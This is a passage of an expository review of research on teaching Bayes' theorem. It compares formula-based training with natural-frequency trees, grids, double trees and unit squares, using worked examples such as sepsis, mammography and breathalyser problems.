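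Jeffrey's rule takes the 80% as given. It is the person's opinion after the glimpse, so it already includes what they expected to see. If they give each bag a probability of 50%, red and blue chips are equally likely, and a glimpse that favours red by 4 to 1 makes them 80% sure of red. But someone who gives the mostly red bag a probability of 70% expects a red chip 58% of the time, and the same glimpse should make them about 85% sure. A teacher who presents 80% as the strength of the glimpse would repeat the confusion between a posterior and a likelihood.

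### Two ways to teach the step

One way to teach updating is to let students revise an opinion several times, using each posterior as the next prior. If the first four chips are red, red, blue and red, the probability of the mostly red bag changes as follows:

| Chip | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | 70% |
| Red | 70% | 84.5% |
| Blue | 84.5% | 70% |
| Red | 70% | 84.5% |

The second row, for example, is 0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49/0.58 = 84.5%. Students can see that the same 70% is the posterior for one chip and the prior for the next, so "prior" and "posterior" are not fixed labels. They can also check that updating on the chips in another order, or all at once, gives the same result.

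The likelihoods stay at 70% and 30% because the experimenter puts each chip back, so once we know which bag it is, earlier draws don't change the probabilities for the next one. Students need to learn this condition along with the method. If two witnesses report the same draw, multiplying by 7/3 for each report would count the evidence twice.

Seeing the evidence in steps is not enough by itself to make people less conservative. Edwards's group compared people who could keep their previous estimate and adjust it with people who in effect started again each time, and both were about equally conservative. But the participants gave intuitive estimates, so the experiment doesn't show whether teaching them to calculate each step would help.

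Rouder and Morey (2019), in *Teaching Bayes' Theorem*, recommend another way, for advanced undergraduates and new graduate students. They divide both sides of the theorem by the prior:

P(H|E) / P(H) = P(E|H) / P(E).

The left side is how many times more probable the hypothesis has become. The right side is how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence compared with the average for all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. With the poker chips, the mostly red bag gives exactly 8 red chips in 12 draws 23.1% of the time, and the other bag 0.8% of the time. The average is 11.9%, and 23.1/11.9 is about 1.93. The probability of the mostly red bag therefore rises by a factor of 1.93, from 50% to 97%.

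This form also gives the missing denominator a meaning, as the overall probability of the result. In the Down syndrome problem, a positive test has a probability of 75% if the child is affected and 7.1% overall. It is therefore about 10.6 times as probable if the child is affected as it is overall, so a positive test raises the probability that the child is affected by the same factor, from 3% to 31.7%.

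Rouder and Morey adopted the ratio because their students had concentrated on the final answer instead of the change from prior to posterior. The students had learned that the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, which let them ignore P(E). Some students also think P(E) should be 1 because the evidence has occurred. To correct this, Rouder and Morey ask students to treat the probabilities as predictions made before anyone has seen the data. The probabilities a hypothesis assigns to all possible results must add up to 100%, so raising the probability of one result means lowering the probability of others.

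In one of Rouder and Morey's exercises, a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, and students compare possible values for its chance of heads. With a prior that slightly favours high values, the data double the plausibility of a 75% chance and multiply that of a 30% chance by 0.07. Rouder and Morey report that students come to see the theorem as a way of updating beliefs, but this is their impression as teachers, and they did not test the approach against other methods. The updating factor also depends on the prior as well as the evidence, which is easy to miss. If the prior for the mostly red bag were 90%, the same 12 chips would raise it by a factor of only 1.11, because it could not rise above 100%. The likelihood ratio would still be 29.6 because it does not depend on the prior, which is one advantage of lessons built on odds.

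### Updating without lessons

Edwards's participants were university students, but Girotto and Gonzalez found in 2008 that children from about the age of five also took new information into account when they made choices and judged chances.

A box of eight chips shows what a task like this requires. Four chips are square and all of them are black. The other four are round, and three of these are white and one is black. Someone draws a chip and hides it. Black is the better guess, because five of the eight chips are black. Then the child hears that the chip is round, and white becomes the better guess, because three of the four round chips are white. Bayes' theorem gives the same 3/4:

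P(white | round) = P(round | white) × P(white) / P(round) = 1 × 3/8 / (1/2) = 3/4.

The child only needs to ignore the square chips and see which colour is more common among the rest. This is the simplest form of updating, in which one discards the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out and judges by what remains.

Schooling does not seem to be necessary either. In 2014, Laura Fontanari and colleagues tested adults from two Maya groups in Guatemala, the Kaqchikel and the K'iche', who had never been to school and could not read. In the tasks, the chances were visible, and some tasks gave new information that should change a person's guess. The adults did about as well as Maya schoolchildren and people in a Western comparison group. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, take this as evidence that statistical intuitions develop regardless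 of culture or education.

They also describe experiments with babies. In one, an experimenter draws several balls from a box without looking and then reveals the rest of the contents. Eight-month-olds look longer if the sample was mostly red and the box turns out to be mostly white, which suggests that the sample led them to expect something else. Eleven-month-olds disregard balls that are stuck to the box and could not have been drawn. Longer looking indicates surprise, though, and a mismatch can surprise a baby who hasn't weighed one hypothesis against another.

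These results don't show that people know Bayes' theorem. The children and the Maya adults could do well without stating a rule, multiplying a prior by a likelihood or explaining why the method works. People who update conservatively can also pass a task that requires only the better guess. In the example, the probability of a white chip should rise from 37.5% to 75%, but a child whose estimate rose only to 55% would still choose white. Edwards's students would probably have passed such a test, since they too updated in the right direction.

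Children can also sometimes find the exact answer if they have something to count. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave schoolchildren screening-style problems with a small picture for each person. Children who had learned nothing about probability solved 22% to 32% of the problems in second grade and 50% to 60% in fourth grade. Children with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic, solved about half. Seventh-graders given written counts instead of pictures solved about two-thirds. These children computed a posterior but had no earlier opinion to revise, so the task differs from changing a guess about a hidden chip.

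Schulze and Hertwig think that much depends on whether people experience chances or read a description of them. Babies see the balls, while adults in the mammography problem read percentages. The bag task combines the two, because people watch the draws but the experimenter tells them what is in the bags. It is also harder than the children's tasks because a red chip rules out neither bag, so people can't discard one and count what is left. They have to work out how much each chip favours one bag and then combine the evidence from all the chips, which is where untaught adults fall short.

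## The two-hour tutorial

Most people fail the standard problems without help. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two ways of teaching people to solve them. One version of their computer tutorial taught students to put probabilities into Bayes' theorem, and the others taught them to turn the probabilities into natural frequencies first. Both approaches worked well initially. But five weeks later, the students who had learned the formula had lost most of their gain, while those who had learned to use natural frequencies had kept theirs.

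### What the learners did

One of the training problems is about sepsis, or blood poisoning. At an outpatient clinic, 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, 80% have high fever, chills and skin lesions, and so do 10% of the patients without it. How likely is a patient with these symptoms to have sepsis?

In the formula version, the learner first matches the numbers in the text to the parts of the theorem. P(H) is 0.1, P(E|H) is 0.8 and P(E|not H) is 0.1. The learner then works out that P(not H) is 0.9 and puts everything into the long formula:

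P(H|E) = 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08/0.17 = 47%.

A second version uses a grid of 100 squares, each standing for one patient:

1. Shade 10 squares for the patients with sepsis.
2. Put a plus sign in 8 of the 10 shaded squares, for the patients with sepsis who have the symptoms.
3. Put a plus sign in 9 of the 90 unshaded squares, for the patients without sepsis who have the symptoms.
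4. Count the squares with a plus sign. There are 17, and 8 of them are shaded, so the answer is 8/17, or 47%.

A third version shows the same counts in a tree. The 100 patients split into 10 with sepsis and 90 without. The 10 then split into 8 with the symptoms and 2 without, and the 90 split into 9 with the symptoms and 81 without. The learner then divides 8 by 8 + 9.

Each version began with worked examples. Learners then solved more problems themselves, with feedback and help from the program. In a later paper, *Improving Statistical Reasoning by Using the Right Representational Format*, Sedlmeier (2002) argued that "successful learning needs doing" and gave this practice as much weight as the counts.

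### Five weeks later

All the test problems gave probabilities, so students who had learned to use counts had to translate the numbers before they could begin. Hoffrage and colleagues, a team that includes Gigerenzer, report these success rates from one of the experiments:

| Training | Before | Just after | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0% | about 65% | about 20% |
| Counts, with a grid or tree | 10% | 90% | 90% |

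Fenwick and colleagues report slightly lower scores just after training, about 60% for the formula and 75% to 90% for counts. They also note that both groups could solve types of problem they had not practised. The formula group had therefore learned a method that worked on new problems, but most of its members later forgot it.

However, when Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer paid formula-trained students for correct answers, the students still solved about 70% of the problems at the later test. Some said in interviews that they had gone over the material beforehand to earn the bonus, so their scores reflected revision as well as memory. This shows that people can keep the formula for weeks if they have a reason to practise it. The students who learned to use counts did about as well without being paid.

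Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer attributed the difference to the format of the numbers. In their view, natural frequencies suit the human mind and "do part of the cognitive work". But the students who used counts also built a picture and had less arithmetic to do, while the formula group used an equation. The experiments show that learning with counts, a picture and easier arithmetic lasts longer than learning with the equation, but they can't show which of the three is responsible.

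### In the classroom

A computer tutorial in a laboratory gives each learner undivided attention, which a lecture does not. In *Teaching bayesian reasoning*, Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage (2002) therefore tried both methods, frequency trees and the formula, with medical students in a one-hour class. Before the class, 0.9% of the frequency-tree group and 3% of the formula group could solve the problem. Two months later, 47% of the frequency-tree group and 16% of the formula group solved a problem stated in probabilities.

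The benefit of counts thus lasted in an ordinary classroom, and for longer than the five weeks in Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's study. However, more than half of the frequency group failed, compared with very few in the laboratory. The researchers tested the class only after two months, so we can't tell whether the formula group learned less or forgot more.

Other medical schools have used similar classes. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, a study of test interpretation, describes a one-hour course in frequency trees for groups of up to 20 students. After a five-minute introduction, the students practise on medical tests from their current coursework, using realistic error rates and base rates.

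The best evidence about forgetting comes from Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*. In the study, 113 students each learned one of four methods: the formula, a two-by-two table of counts, a frequency grid or a frequency tree. Every group got written instructions for a mammogram problem, a demonstration and a chance to ask questions. Immediately afterwards, all four groups did equally well on new problems, so the later comparison had an even starting point. Four weeks later, the formula group solved fewer problems than any other group and understood the reasoning less well.

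The groups had been equal at the start, so poorer learning on the day probably doesn't explain the gap. Ruscio's result also suggests that the type of picture matters little as long as it contains counts, which is useful for teachers because medical courses already use the two-by-two table. Steckelberg, Balgenorth and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining computation of predictive values*, expected the table to work better than the tree. They gave 184 students with no statistical training a self-study tutorial on either the table or the tree, and tested them four weeks later without the instructions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation*, cite research showing that training with tables can be as effective as training with trees.

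### Harder problems

A student who has learned to handle one test with two possible results may not know what to do with the result of a second test. Hoffrage and colleagues studied this in 2015 with 78 advanced medical students in Berlin. Each student got a two-page sheet that explained how to solve the ordinary mammography problem, and then tried two harder problems. In one, a mammogram could be positive, negative or unclear. In the other, a woman had a positive mammogram followed by a positive ultrasound.

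The count version of the two-test problem describes 10,000 women, of whom 100 have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80 of these 100 and for 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. The ultrasound is then positive for 76 of the 80 and for 38 of the 950. Of the 114 women who test positive twice, 76, or two-thirds, have cancer. A student using a tree only needs to add another layer of branches, while one using the formula has to apply it twice, first to get 7.8% after the mammogram and then with 7.8% as the new prior.

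| What the sheet taught | Format of the harder problems | Unclear-result problem | Two-test problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting probabilities into the formula | Probabilities | 18% | 22% |
| Translating probabilities into a tree of counts | Probabilities | 40% | 40% |
| Using a tree when the counts are given | Counts | 73% | 81% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both groups had to solve problems stated in probabilities, though the groups were small. Ten of the 25 students who learned to translate solved each problem, compared with five or six of the 27 who learned the formula. The third group had different training and an easier test. In an earlier experiment, similar students with no instruction solved the count versions 59% and 38% of the time.

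The formula sheet helped some students. Without any instruction, only 1% and 6% of students had solved the probability versions, so some of the formula group must have worked out how to extend the theorem to a case the sheet didn't cover. The two-test problem may also have been harder for them than it needed to be. The probability version gives the ultrasound's error rates for women with and without cancer, and the solver must assume that these rates are the same for women whose mammograms were positive, whereas the count version states this outright.

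These results don't show how much the students would forget, because they kept the sheet while they worked and took no later test. Trees also become unwieldy as tests are added. With ten tests that can each be positive or negative, the bottom layer would have 2,048 numbers.

Even a very short lesson can help. In *Improving Accuracy on Bayesian Inference Problems Using a Brief Tutorial*, Talboy and Schneider (2016) had people build a graph or a table from an example problem and then showed them how to calculate the answer, all in less than ten minutes. According to Fenwick and colleagues, 70% to 72% of the trained participants then got at least one answer right, compared with just under 55% of untrained ones. The gain was modest and the criterion was easy to meet. The problems also used counts already, so participants didn't have to convert probabilities into counts. The tutorial did make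 people less likely to use the common wrong methods.

### Training without frequencies

If the training works because of the number format, removing the frequencies should weaken it. Sirota, Kostovičová and Vallée-Tourangeau (2015) tested this in *How to train your Bayesian* with two kinds of training. Both used visual aids to show how the groups in a problem fit inside one another, but only one also taught people to restate the problem in frequencies. The other used only the language of chances and risks.

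Both kinds of training worked. Fenwick and colleagues report success rates of 64% to 74% just after training and about 55% a week later, well above those of an untrained comparison group. They also calculated a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for comparing two hypotheses about an experiment. The results were five times as probable if the two kinds of training were equally good as if one was better. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that they were equally good. Someone who began with even odds on the two hypotheses should now give equal effectiveness a probability of 5/6, or about 83%.

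Sirota and colleagues concluded that learners had picked up a general way to picture the problem, which they could then apply to other problems whatever the format. This bears on why counts help, and it also suggests that teachers who dislike rewriting every percentage as a count can still show students which group is part of which. The study is not evidence for teaching the formula alone, because both groups learned with pictures. A week is also a short time compared with the four weeks to two months of the other studies.

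Pictures without counts also helped in another study. Fenwick and colleagues describe training by Jeffrey Starns and colleagues in which bar lengths represent probabilities, much like the beam that one participant in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's research invented. Trained people gave answers much closer to the correct odds, and they kept the benefit when they worked without the bars. The method is less suitable for very small or very large probabilities, perhaps because a bar for a 0.1% base rate is almost too short to see.

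### Students who already knew the formula

The most direct challenge to Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's result comes from South Korea. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 231 students at two medical schools to watch one of two 15-minute videos, which taught them either to build a tree of counts or to use the formula. The students answered two multiple-choice questions before the video, five straight after it, and five more at home a month later. The later test also included two questions about defective materials and incorrect tax returns, to see whether students could use the method outside medicine.

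Overall, the two videos worked equally well. The tree group got 87% right just after the video and 72% a month later, and the formula group got 86% and 68%. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. But the results differed between students who had already taken a class on the accuracy of medical tests and those who hadn't.

| Earlier class | Video | Before | Just after | One month later | Non-medical questions |
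|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Tree | 69% | 87% | 75% | 83% |
| No | Formula | 69% | 87% | 59% | 66% |
| Yes | Tree | 68% | 87% | 71% | 71% |
| Yes | Formula | 70% | 85% | 74% | 75% |

Among students who had not taken an earlier class, the result looks like Ruscio's. The two groups scored about the same just after the video, and then the formula group's scores fell much further. Among students who had taken a class, the formula group did slightly better a month later, but chance could again explain the difference. Among those who had taken a class and also answered both opening questions correctly, the formula group did clearly better, getting 85% right a month after the video, compared with 77% for the tree group.

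Kim and colleagues suggest that the formula video served as revision for these students. The students may also have been reluctant to give up a method they knew, the Einstellung effect that Weber and colleagues saw in Regensburg. The students' written working supports this. In the group taught to use trees, only 28% of those with an earlier class drew one, compared with 50% of those without. Because some of the students with an earlier class were not using what the video had taught them, their scores are a poor measure of how well people remember trees.

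The formula video was also better than the formula lessons in some earlier studies. It used a two-by-two table of counts to explain where the formula came from before showing students how to use it. Korean courses often do this, and it may have helped the formula group understand the equation instead of just memorising it.

These results have several limitations. The researchers decided to compare students with and without earlier classes only after registering the trial, and they looked at the students with perfect opening scores only after seeing how many there were. They also lost 55 of the 231 students before the final test, 32 of them from the formula group. The scores just after the video include these students but the scores a month later don't, so part of each drop may come from the change in who took the test. Students took the final test at home, unsupervised and with plenty of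 distractions.

The students' scores before any training were also oddly high. They got 69% right, though in most studies hardly anyone solves such problems, and those with no earlier class did as well as the rest. The multiple-choice format partly explains this. One question gave a base rate of 1%, a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%. The correct answer was about 9%, and the wrong options were 1% (the base rate), 90% (the true-positive rate) and 81% (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate). A student who realised that a positive test must raise the probability, but that most positives would be false, could choose 9% without calculating anything.

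The students had also got into medical school against fierce competition, and "no earlier class" meant only that they had not studied the accuracy of medical tests. Some may have learned conditional probability in mathematics lessons, so their scores are not good evidence that able people work out the rule on their own.

### Why the formula fades

The studies agree that newcomers forget the formula faster than they forget how to work with counts. Ruscio and the Korean trial both found this in groups that had done equally well just after the lesson. One possible reason is that the long version of the formula has four different probabilities to put in the right places, and a student who forgets one may not notice that the result is wrong. A student who forgets part of the tree method can start again with 100 patients and ask how many are ill and how many of those have the symptoms.

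But students don't always forget formulas. The paid students in Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's experiment kept most of their gain, and Korean students who had met the material before remembered the formula at least as well as the tree. Both groups had gone over the material more than once. Practice helps with this subject in general. In *Repeated testing improves achievement in a blended learning approach for risk competence*, Spreckelsen and Juenger report a randomised trial in which adding repeated tests to a course on risk improved medical students' results. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer accepted that students can learn to use the rule, since otherwise "there would be no experts in statistics".

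The lack of a picture is only a partial explanation. The Korean formula video included a table of counts, but students new to the subject who watched it still lost 28 percentage points in a month, compared with 12 for those who learned the tree. Seeing a picture while a teacher explains the formula may not be enough. The students who learned the tree had a reason to remember it because they used it to solve the problems, while those who learned the formula no longer needed the table after the explanation.

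The evidence therefore favours a combination of the two explanations. People quickly forget a formula they have learned once and not used again, and they need less practice to remember a method based on a picture. Sirota and colleagues' results suggest that the picture does not have to contain frequencies. It is still unclear whether formula learners would catch up if everyone practised equally. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's paid students chose whether to revise, and the Korean students had taken their earlier classes before the trial began. A fairer test would teach newcomers either the formula or the tree, schedule the same review sessions for both groups, and test them again several months later.

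## The trial of four courses

Most of the successful tutorials combined counts with a picture, so researchers could not separate the effects of the two. Steib and colleagues tried to separate them by randomly assigning 515 German law and medical students to one of four short courses or to no course. They tested everyone before, just after and about eight weeks later. The students who learned the double tree, a diagram that schools rarely use, did best on both later tests. The researchers had also expected the unit square, another diagram, to be among the best, but students who learned it gained no more than those who learned to use counts without a diagram.

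### The courses

| Course | Uses counts | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree | Yes | Double tree |
| Unit square | Yes | Unit square |
| Natural frequencies alone | Yes | None |
| School course | No | Tree with probabilities |

Each group, including the one with no course, had 103 students. The courses ran on computers and took 32 minutes on average, about 10 of them for practice. The tests were harder than many in this field because every problem gave three probabilities and no diagram. Students could draw on scrap paper and had to type their answer as a percentage. An answer counted as correct if it was within half a percentage point of the true value, which ruled out all the well-known wrong answers. The law students' problems were about topics such as lie detectors, paternity tests and software that recognises banned football fans, and the medical students' problems were about tests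 for Covid, HIV and pregnancy. The later tests also gave the law students a medical problem and the medical students a legal one.

An earlier paper, *How to Train Novices in Bayesian Reasoning* (Büchter, Eichler and colleagues, 2022), describes how the team developed the courses. The team used 4C/ID, a model for teaching complex skills, and tried the courses on law and medical students, who improved and thought the material relevant to their future work.

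All four courses explained the technical terms, worked through an example and then set a practice problem with feedback. The law students practised on a breathalyser problem. In the problem, 10% of the people who take the test are drunk, and the test is positive for 93% of those who are drunk and for 50% of those who are sober. The students had to work out how likely it is that someone who tests positive is drunk.

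### Drawing the two diagrams

Binder (2026), in *Verwirrungen mit bedingten Wahrscheinlichkeiten und Zugänge zum besseren Verständnis*, a workshop talk on teaching probability, breaks the double tree into small steps. For the breathalyser, they go like this:

1. Write "everyone tested" at the top of the page, with branches down to "drunk" and "sober". Draw two branches from each of these to a middle row of four groups: drunk and positive, drunk and negative, sober and positive, sober and negative.
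2. Write "positive" and "negative" below the middle row. Connect each word to its two groups above, and connect both words to a second "everyone tested" at the bottom.
3. Write the three percentages from the problem on their branches.
4. Choose an imaginary group, such as 1,000 people, and put that number at the top and the bottom.
5. Fill in the counts from the top. There are 100 drunk people and 900 sober ones, so the middle row is 93, 7, 450 and 450. Adding the two positive groups gives 543, and adding the two negative groups gives 457.
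6. Read off the answer, 93 out of 543, or 17.1%.

The upper half of the diagram is an ordinary tree, and the lower half is an upside-down tree that sorts the same people by test result. The lower tree has a single node for all 543 people who test positive, which an ordinary tree lacks. Readers can use the same diagram to answer other questions, such as how many of the 457 people who test negative are sober (450).

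The unit square shows the same people as areas:

1. Draw a square to represent everyone tested.
2. Draw a vertical line one-tenth of the way across. The narrow strip on the left is the drunk people and the wide strip on the right is the sober ones.
3. Draw a horizontal line across the left strip, 93% of the way up, and another across the right strip, halfway up. The people below the lines test positive.
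4. Write the counts in the four rectangles. The lower two contain 93 and 450 people.
5. Divide the lower left rectangle by the two lower rectangles together, which gives 93/543 again.

The lower left rectangle is 0.1 wide and 0.93 high. Multiplying the two applies the multiplication rule and gives an area of 0.093. The two lower rectangles have a total area of 0.543, which is P(E). The drawing also makes it easy to see how far the false positives outnumber the true positives.

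The course on natural frequencies alone taught the same translation into counts but without any diagrams. The school course began by revising the addition and multiplication rules, then used a tree with only percentages. In the breathalyser problem, the tree's paths end in 9.3% and 45%, and the student divides 9.3 by their sum, 54.3. Experienced teachers helped to design this course so that the usual school method would get a fair test.

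### What the students learned

Steib and colleagues estimated the results for a student with average school mathematics grades. Such a student got 15% of the problems right at the start. The table shows how many percentage points each group gained.

| Group | Gain just after | Gain after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree | 57 | 42 |
| School course | 43 | 23 |
| Natural frequencies alone | 41 | 19 |
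| Unit square | 39 | 18 |
| No course | 11 | 10 |

A student who learned the double tree would therefore have solved 72% of the problems just after the course and 57% two months later. The group's actual averages were similar. In *Bayesianisches Denken trainieren*, a short summary of the trial, Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025) report 13% before the course, 70% just after it and 56% two months later.

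Students who took no course also improved, probably because they had practised on the first test, and two of its questions reappeared on each later test. Many earlier studies had no group without a course, so some of the gains they reported may have come from practice with the test. Beyond the gain made without a course, the double-tree course raised scores by 46 points at first and 32 after eight weeks. The other three raised them by about 30 points at first but only 8 to 13 after eight weeks.

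The differences between those three courses were small enough to be due to chance. The school course's result is surprising because it used no counts, which had worked so well in the earlier tutorials. In this trial, students who learned with a picture but no counts did about as well as those who learned with counts but no picture, and both groups forgot much of what they had learned.

The double tree course had both, and students remembered far more of it. But no group learned an ordinary tree with counts, the diagram in Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's tutorial. So we can't tell how much the lower half of the double tree contributed, or whether students would have done just as well with counts in a tree they already knew.

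Some evidence suggests that the students learned more than a routine. The tests also included questions about negative results, such as how likely someone who tests negative is to be sober. The courses never covered this calculation, but students did about as well on these questions as on the others. They also did about as well on problems from the other subject.

All the courses reduced the usual errors. Just after the course, the transposed conditional was less common in all three groups that learned a diagram than in the group that learned counts alone, where it fell about as much as with no course. Even when 93% is written as "93 out of 100", students can still mistake it for the answer. A diagram may help by making them look for the group that the question is about.

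Both law and medical students did best with the double tree. Law students did better with the unit square than with counts alone, while medical students did worse with it. After eight weeks, neither medical students who had learned the unit square nor law students who had learned counts alone had a clear advantage over those who had taken no course.

### Why the unit square did worse than expected

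Steib and colleagues checked what each student had drawn on scrap paper and found that many in the unit square group had stopped using the diagram, which may explain the result.

| Group | Drew the course's diagram just after | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| School course | 86% | 78% |
| Double tree | 79% | 50% |
| Unit square | 58% | 22% |

Another 10% of the double tree group drew a double tree at the end but filled it with probabilities instead of counts. Students already knew trees from school, so they only had to add a second one and put in the counts. The square was new, and they had to remember which line to draw first and what each length meant. Some may have remembered how to draw it and chosen not to.

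Being easy to remember is not enough to make a diagram useful either. Most of the school group could still draw their tree after eight weeks, but the average student in that group would have solved only 38% of the problems. The school tree shows the paths, but students still have to work out which ones to add and what to divide by. The double tree was harder to remember but more useful once students had drawn it.

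The square also suited some problems badly. In the football problem, only 0.5% of the people scanned are banned fans. In a square 10 cm wide, their strip would be half a millimetre across, too thin to write a number in. The order of the steps may also have mattered. To keep the courses parallel, the researchers had students place the lines by percentages before they thought about counts. An earlier pencil-and-paper course, which Steib and colleagues describe, used counts from the start and mostly avoided tiny base rates. Its students went from about 10% correct before the course to between 80% and 90% just after it, so the trial may have tested a poor way of teaching the square.

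The researchers had expected more from the unit square because people do well when they are given a finished one. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler (2017), in *The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets*, gave 148 students either a finished square or a finished tree, both with counts, and asked them for five proportions. The two groups did equally well on four, but the square group did better on the share of carnations among the red flowers, which is the kind of proportion that Bayes' theorem needs. In a second experiment with 143 students, the square group also solved more full problems.

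Later comparisons were less favourable to the square. In *How to Improve Performance in Bayesian Inference Tasks* (2019), Böcherer-Linder and Eichler compared five finished diagrams and found that a plain two-by-two table worked slightly better than the unit square. The main visible difference is that the square is drawn to scale, so the scale evidently didn't help. A later review, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, notes that people in the same study did far better with a grid of small icons than with the square.

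However, Steib and colleagues point out that the best diagram to read is not always the best one to teach. A problem with a small base rate might need 10,000 icons, which is too many to draw in an exam. A course based on the tree with probabilities worked as well as two of the other courses, even though that tree barely helps people who receive it without instruction. The double tree works well for both reading and teaching. Binder, Steib and Krauss (2023), in *Von Baumdiagrammen über Doppelbäume zu Häufigkeitsnetzen*, gave finished diagrams to 269 school pupils, who had never seen a double tree or a related diagram called a frequency net. Those two diagrams helped the pupils the most.

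### School mathematics grades

The trial also recorded each student's final school mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 15. The medical students averaged 12.7 and the law students 9.7, and this difference accounts for much of the medical students' lead on all three tests. Without a course, however, good grades helped little. On the first test, a student well above average in mathematics would have solved about 20% of the problems, compared with 15% for an average student.

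Grades mattered more for learning. The next table shows the gains for a weaker student (a grade of about 8) and a stronger one (about 14), calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Group | Weaker student, just after | Stronger student, just after | Weaker student, eight weeks | Stronger student, eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree | 57 | 57 | 33 | 51 |
| School course | 36 | 50 | 14 | 32 |
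| Natural frequencies alone | 35 | 47 | 13 | 25 |
| Unit square | 29 | 49 | 10 | 26 |
| No course | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 |

In most of the courses, students who were already better at mathematics learned more. Education researchers call this a Matthew effect, after the Gospel line about giving more to those who already have. The double tree course was the exception at first, with weaker and stronger students gaining equally. Steib and colleagues suggest the double tree gives weaker students more support because it combines counts with branches they already know, while the square may demand more mathematical skill. Some of the strongest students may also have got every question right after the double tree course, which would hide any further advantage.

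The double tree suited weaker and stronger students equally well only at first. By the end, the stronger student had lost only 6 points of the gain from it, but the weaker one had lost 24. The individual figures are uncertain, and the effect of grades differed clearly only between the double tree and the square, just after the lesson. The abstract of the 2025 paper describes the double tree as "equally suited to all levels" of achievement, which is true only of the first test after the course. After eight weeks it was still the best course for weaker students, whose gains from the square were by then about the same as with no course.

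### When one of the numbers changes

A student can calculate 17.1% without knowing whether the answer would rise or fall if more people were drunk. The researchers call this second skill covariation, which means understanding how the answer changes when an input changes. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* (Steib, Krauss and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police officer who notices that positive results from the same breathalyser seem more reliable early on New Year's Day, when more of the drivers are drunk.

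The table shows what happens to the 1,000 people in the breathalyser problem when one input changes and the other two stay the same.

| Change | Drunk and positive | Sober and positive | Probability of being drunk after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 450 | 17.1% |
| Base rate rises from 10% to 30% | 279 | 350 | 44.4% |
| True-positive rate rises from 93% to 100% | 100 | 450 | 18.2% |
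| False-positive rate falls from 50% to 5% | 93 | 45 | 67.4% |

Making the test catch every drunk driver hardly changes the answer, because most of the positives still come from sober people. Reducing false positives changes it far more. A change in the base rate is the hardest to follow because it affects both groups at once. In the unit square, the vertical line moves right, so one of the lower rectangles grows as the other shrinks. In the double tree, the student has to trace the change through the counts on both sides.

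The trial's courses also included training in covariation. Students watched videos and moved sliders for the three inputs, and those who learned the double tree could see each count change. In the tests, students then had to say whether the answer would fall, stay the same or rise when an input changed. Binder, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *How to understand covariation in Bayesian reasoning situations*, reported early results for the four courses combined.

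| Input that changed | Group | Before | Just after | Eight to ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Courses | 42% | 69% | 62% |
| Base rate | No course | 41% | 52% | 49% |
| True-positive rate | Courses | 68% | 79% | 77% |
| True-positive rate | No course | 71% | 74% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | Courses | 66% | 79% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | No course | 66% | 79% | 76% |

Most students already knew that a positive result is stronger evidence when the test is more accurate, and the courses added little. But when the base rate changed, students scored only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing before the course, and the training clearly improved their scores. These questions need no arithmetic, so poor calculation can't explain the low scores. Many students didn't know which way the base rate moves the answer.

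The pattern was different in the 2023 study, in which 229 trainee mathematics teachers worked from completed double trees or unit squares with counts. They solved only 45% of the ordinary calculations but 64% of the covariation questions, and the choice of diagram made almost no difference. This time the covariation questions about the false-positive rate were the hardest, with 53% correct, compared with 68% for the base rate. Trainees who got the calculation right did much better on the false-positive questions (67% to 70%, depending on question format) than those who got it wrong (35% to 43%). Someone who leaves false positives out of the denominator has no reason to think that the false-positive rate affects the answer.

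Choosing the right direction of change is also easier than explaining it. Büchter, Eichler and colleagues (2024), in *Covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations*, asked 173 trainee teachers to give reasons for their answers. Only seven gave a complete explanation, five of them about the false-positive rate. One of the five had a version of the problem in which 90 drunk people and 450 sober people tested positive. This trainee imagined 700 sober people testing positive instead, and saw that 90/790 is smaller than 90/540. Explanations were poorest when the base rate changed. The researchers could classify 40 trainees' reasons about the base rate, and 26 of these trainees did not correctly describe the effect on either the true positives or the false positives.

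The unit square made no difference here, although the researchers had expected it to help because moving a line changes the areas smoothly. They suggest that asking about the false-positive rate could help students with ordinary calculations, since it draws attention to the group that beginners tend to overlook. Nobody has yet tested this as a way of teaching.

### In schools

Steib and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on the usual school method, the probability tree, and ask why textbooks still rely on it. The trial gives teachers a good reason to try the double tree, but it does not show that the probability tree is especially bad, since that course did as well as two others. The participants were university students, and the researchers recommend testing the double tree with younger learners. They expect similar results because experts and beginners benefit about equally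 from finished diagrams and counts, but drawing a diagram from memory is a different skill.

Volunteers in a laboratory are also easier to teach than a class. Each student received about $75 for attending all three tests. The payment kept everyone in the study until the end, an advantage over trials that lose many participants, but school pupils have no such reason to sit through two and a half hours of tests and teaching. The students had one short course and no revision sessions, so the trial doesn't show how much of the double tree they would have remembered with practice.

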